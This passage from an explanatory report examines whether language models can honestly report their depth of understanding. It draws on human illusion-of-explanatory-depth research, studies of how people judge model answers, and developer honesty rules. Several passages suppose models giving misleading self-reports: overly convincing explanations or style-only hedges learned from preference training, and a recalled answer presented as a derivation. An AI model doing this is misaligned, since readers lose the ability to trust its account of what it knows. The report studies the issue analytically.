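| The same model trained on another model's record | Its own record taught it nothing specific |

Researchers should separately score questions on which models disagree. If most models understand B more deeply than A but the model being tested understands A more deeply, choosing by the average of other models will always give the wrong answer. Kim and Moon scored such reversed pairs of tasks separately, and their trained models chose correctly on 39% to 63% of them, or around chance. Researchers should also check that *D* has not fallen during training, in case the model has made its reports more accurate by becoming uniformly bad.

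A result from Kim and Moon suggests that the timing of the report matters. They had models answer five questions of each kind without telling them which answers were right. The average probability a model gave its own answers had a partial correlation of 0.26 with its particular strengths and weaknesses, compared with 0.12 for predictions it had stated beforehand. When models instead stated their confidence in words right after each answer, the correlation was only 0.13. A model might therefore report its depth more accurately after attempting a few variants, if training could teach it to use the probabilities it gives its answers. For a fair comparison, the outside predictors would need to see the same attempts.

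## How people read confidence and explanation

A model could pass every test in the last section and still mislead a reader who mistakes fluency for deep understanding. People misjudge their own knowledge in a similar way. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate their understanding of how everyday things work. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

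### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants studied examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to learn how to use a seven-point scale. They rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. These ratings were lower than the ones they gave before trying to explain.

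The drop is moderate. Other researchers estimated it at 0.49 standard deviations, using data from two of the original studies. If the ratings are roughly normal and equally spread, a random rating from before the explanation would be higher than a random one from after it about 64% of the time. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so a general habit of rating oneself highly can't fully explain the overestimate. Later studies found the illusion in children and experts, and for the consequences of policies as well as for devices.

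The illusion varies by topic and person. Graduates overestimate how well they can explain subjects from their own degree, but not everyday technology such as WiFi. Gaviria and Corredor earlier found a larger illusion on topics that people feel they ought to know, but they did not find that effect again in their 2024 experiment, in which 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history.

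Part of the drop may also come from an ambiguous question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that people who ask how a Bluetooth speaker works usually want to know how to pair it with a phone. Someone who rates her understanding highly on that question, then lower once she has to describe radio waves, may have been right both times. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, so an incomplete explanation is not in itself an illusion.

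When people try to explain something, they notice what they can't fill in and correct their estimate of how well they understand it. A model may give an explanation without difficulty even if it understands the topic poorly, since it can define a concept correctly and still misuse it. Asking about the mechanism is a better test for a model because it works much like asking a variant of the original question.

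Readers can also overrate their own understanding. Learners seem particularly prone to this when someone explains something to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. A student who reads a clear answer to question B could therefore overestimate both the model's understanding and her own.

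### How well people judge a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well people can judge a model from its explanations. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities, using P(True) for the trivia questions.

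The first 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice exam | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice exam | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short-answer trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people did only slightly better than guessing. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at this. With GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for other participants.

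People also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers picked questions to spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, although low-confidence questions were rare in the full exam set. This made the sample harder than the full set, so someone who expected the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUCs, which depend only on how well people's ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones. All three models are old, and people may have become better or worse at judging AI answers since the study.

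The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in stated certainty. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people trust the answer more but did not help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, perhaps because the researchers assigned phrases such as "I am sure" at random, so the phrases carried no information about whether an answer was correct.

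### Matching the words to the confidence

To estimate the effect of accurate phrases, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the random phrase matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones for all three models, although the evidence for better separation was weaker for PaLM 2.

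This is a simulation, since no participant used a model whose wording was accurate throughout. With practice, people might learn to rely on accurate phrases more, or they might stop noticing them. The gain also doesn't require readers to judge explanations well. A reader who lowers her estimate whenever she sees "I am not sure" is adopting the model's own confidence. That is useful, but it can't help with A and B, because the model's confidence is the same for both.

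Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it, though outside the experiment they could have looked it up.

Other researchers have studied the wording itself. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording to models' explanations, whether or not they contained errors. It cites earlier work in which hedges lowered trust and confident wording raised it even for wrong answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) asked people to rate how much confidence various hedges express. Most of the models it tested expressed their confidence poorly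 in words, though careful prompting helped considerably.

A phrase can also mean different things to different readers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) chose its hedges using a meta-analysis of the average probability people attach to 35 expressions. If half of readers take "probably" to mean 0.6 and half take it to mean 0.9, the average of 0.75 describes neither group.

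### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One value is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the versions and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

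In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a model should mention its uncertainty whenever that uncertainty would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high. The model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. OpenAI also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

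OpenAI's ranking doesn't determine by itself when a model should hedge. Suppose a confident right answer scores 4 points, a hedged right answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, a confident answer earns 4*p* on average, a hedged one earns 1 + 2*p*, and no answer earns 2. Hedging is then never the single best choice, because the model does best by answering confidently when *p* is above 50% and by not answering when it is below. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, hedging is best between 50% and about 83%. OpenAI did not assign points, but it did say that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.

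Two examples in the 2025 Spec come very close to illustrating the difference between recall and deeper understanding. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from text, and a small change to the text produces a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it. OpenAI wanted the model to give that hash but to recommend a dedicated tool when asked for the hash of "gremlin".

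If the model can't calculate hashes, it must have recalled its correct answer for "hello" and would fail on a different word. OpenAI nevertheless accepted the bare answer as fully compliant, and counted adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor flaw. This is reasonable for someone who only needs that hash. OpenAI also accepted a longer reply explaining that the model is recalling the hash, which is widespread on the web. A reader of that reply learns why the answer is reliable and can infer that other hashes may not be, but the rules did not require the explanation.

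In 2025, OpenAI listed five sources of uncertainty, but none of them covers a model that answers a question correctly and may still fail related ones. OpenAI's general principle could cover this case. It asked models to mention uncertainty that should affect what the user does, and a student who knew that the model fails most variants of B would study differently. OpenAI also asked models to be forthright about their capabilities.

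Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are more general. In the honesty section of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and not to convey beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". The first request resembles ordinary calibration, and the second resembles faithful calibration. Anthropic also considers a deliberately vague answer dishonest if it is meant to avoid controversy or placate someone, so Claude can't safely hedge by default.

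The honesty section does not separate confidence in an answer from depth of understanding. A model that is sure of its memorised answer to B would follow the calibration rule by saying it is sure. But Anthropic also wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. A model that recalled an answer but presented a derivation as how it got there would seem to break this second rule.

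### How developers check compliance

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures whether its models follow the company's Model Spec. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three each. GPT-5 Thinking grades every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often each situation arises. They don't give a separate score for expressing uncertainty.

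Anthropic evaluates how closely Claude follows its constitution. An outside summary, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, lists calibration within the evaluation's broader honesty theme.

A grader that sees only one conversation can check whether a hedge suits the answer given there, but not whether the model would fail on a variant of the question.

### What a reader can check

A model could report its depth of understanding in several forms. Suppose it gets eight of ten rewordings of question B right but only one of ten applications.

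| Form | Example | What a reader could do to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Depth of grasp: 0.45" | Try many variants with known answers |
| Hedge | "I may not fully understand this" | Very little, since almost any result would fit |
| Variants tried | "8 of 10 rewordings right, 1 of 10 applications" | Look at the saved answers or rerun a few |
| Named limit | "I usually fail when applying this to a new case" | Try a new case |

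A number is short and easy to score, but a reader may mistake a robustness of 0.45 for the chance that the answer is correct. The number is also hard to check precisely, although a few variants of the question can reveal a large error. Suppose a reader tries five independent variants and calls a question well understood if the model gets at least four right. She would wrongly reject A (robustness 0.90) about 8% of the time and wrongly accept B (robustness 0.45) about 13% of the time.

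Those checks require her to know the right answers, and the participants in the Steyvers experiments often didn't know them. If she doesn't either, she can still reword the question and look for conflicting answers.

A list of the variants tried gives her the most to inspect and shows that B's weakness is in applications. But a model can write "I tried 20 variants" without having tried any, so separate software should run them and attach the answers. That requires 20 extra answers per question unless developers reuse old results, which may no longer be correct after an update.

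A stated limit is shorter and tells the reader what to avoid. If the model really succeeds on only 10% of applications, one attempt will probably expose the weakness, because a failure is 4.5 times as likely as it would be with an 80% success rate. But the limit has to be specific to be useful. "I can make mistakes on complex problems" is true of every model, so it doesn't help the reader distinguish between them.

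It is probably best for the answer to name a specific limit and for the variants behind it to be available to anyone who wants to check. No experiment seems to have compared how people respond to reports of depth in these forms. A good experiment would ask readers to predict which variants the model will get right, then test whether they check its answers on B more often than on A, since a report that only lowered their trust in both would not be a success.

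### The cost of caveats

Even a model that identifies fragile answers fairly accurately can give many unnecessary warnings. Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers, of which 100 are fragile. If it warns about 80 of the fragile answers and 20% of the rest, it gives 260 warnings, only 31% of them justified. A stricter rule that catches 50 fragile answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest gives 95 warnings, 53% of them justified, but misses half of the fragile answers. Readers may well ignore warnings that are wrong most of the time.

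A warning can also make people doubt a correct answer. In the Steyvers experiments, researchers attached "I am not sure" to right and wrong answers alike, and the phrase lowered participants' confidence. If the model used that phrase for B, the student might reject a right answer. A more accurate warning would be "This answer is very likely right, but I often get changed versions of the question wrong." Readers might still remember only that the model had doubts, so researchers would need to test whether people distinguish the two statements.

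A long caveat could make people trust an answer more. People trusted longer explanations more even when the extra text didn't help them judge the answer, and they might take a careful paragraph about limitations as another sign of expertise. A model could limit the extra text by mentioning how deeply it understands a topic only when that matters. Someone learning a method needs to know how the model does on related questions, but someone who wants a date for a quiz doesn't.

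Modest language can also be only a style. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models write overly convincing explanations partly because developers train them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. If people also like a humble tone, the same training could produce hedges unrelated to the model's ability. To detect this, developers would need to compare how often the model hedges on correct answers when it also gets variants of the question right and when it doesn't, rather than just count hedges. If the rates are the same, the hedges don't indicate how deeply the model understands the topic.
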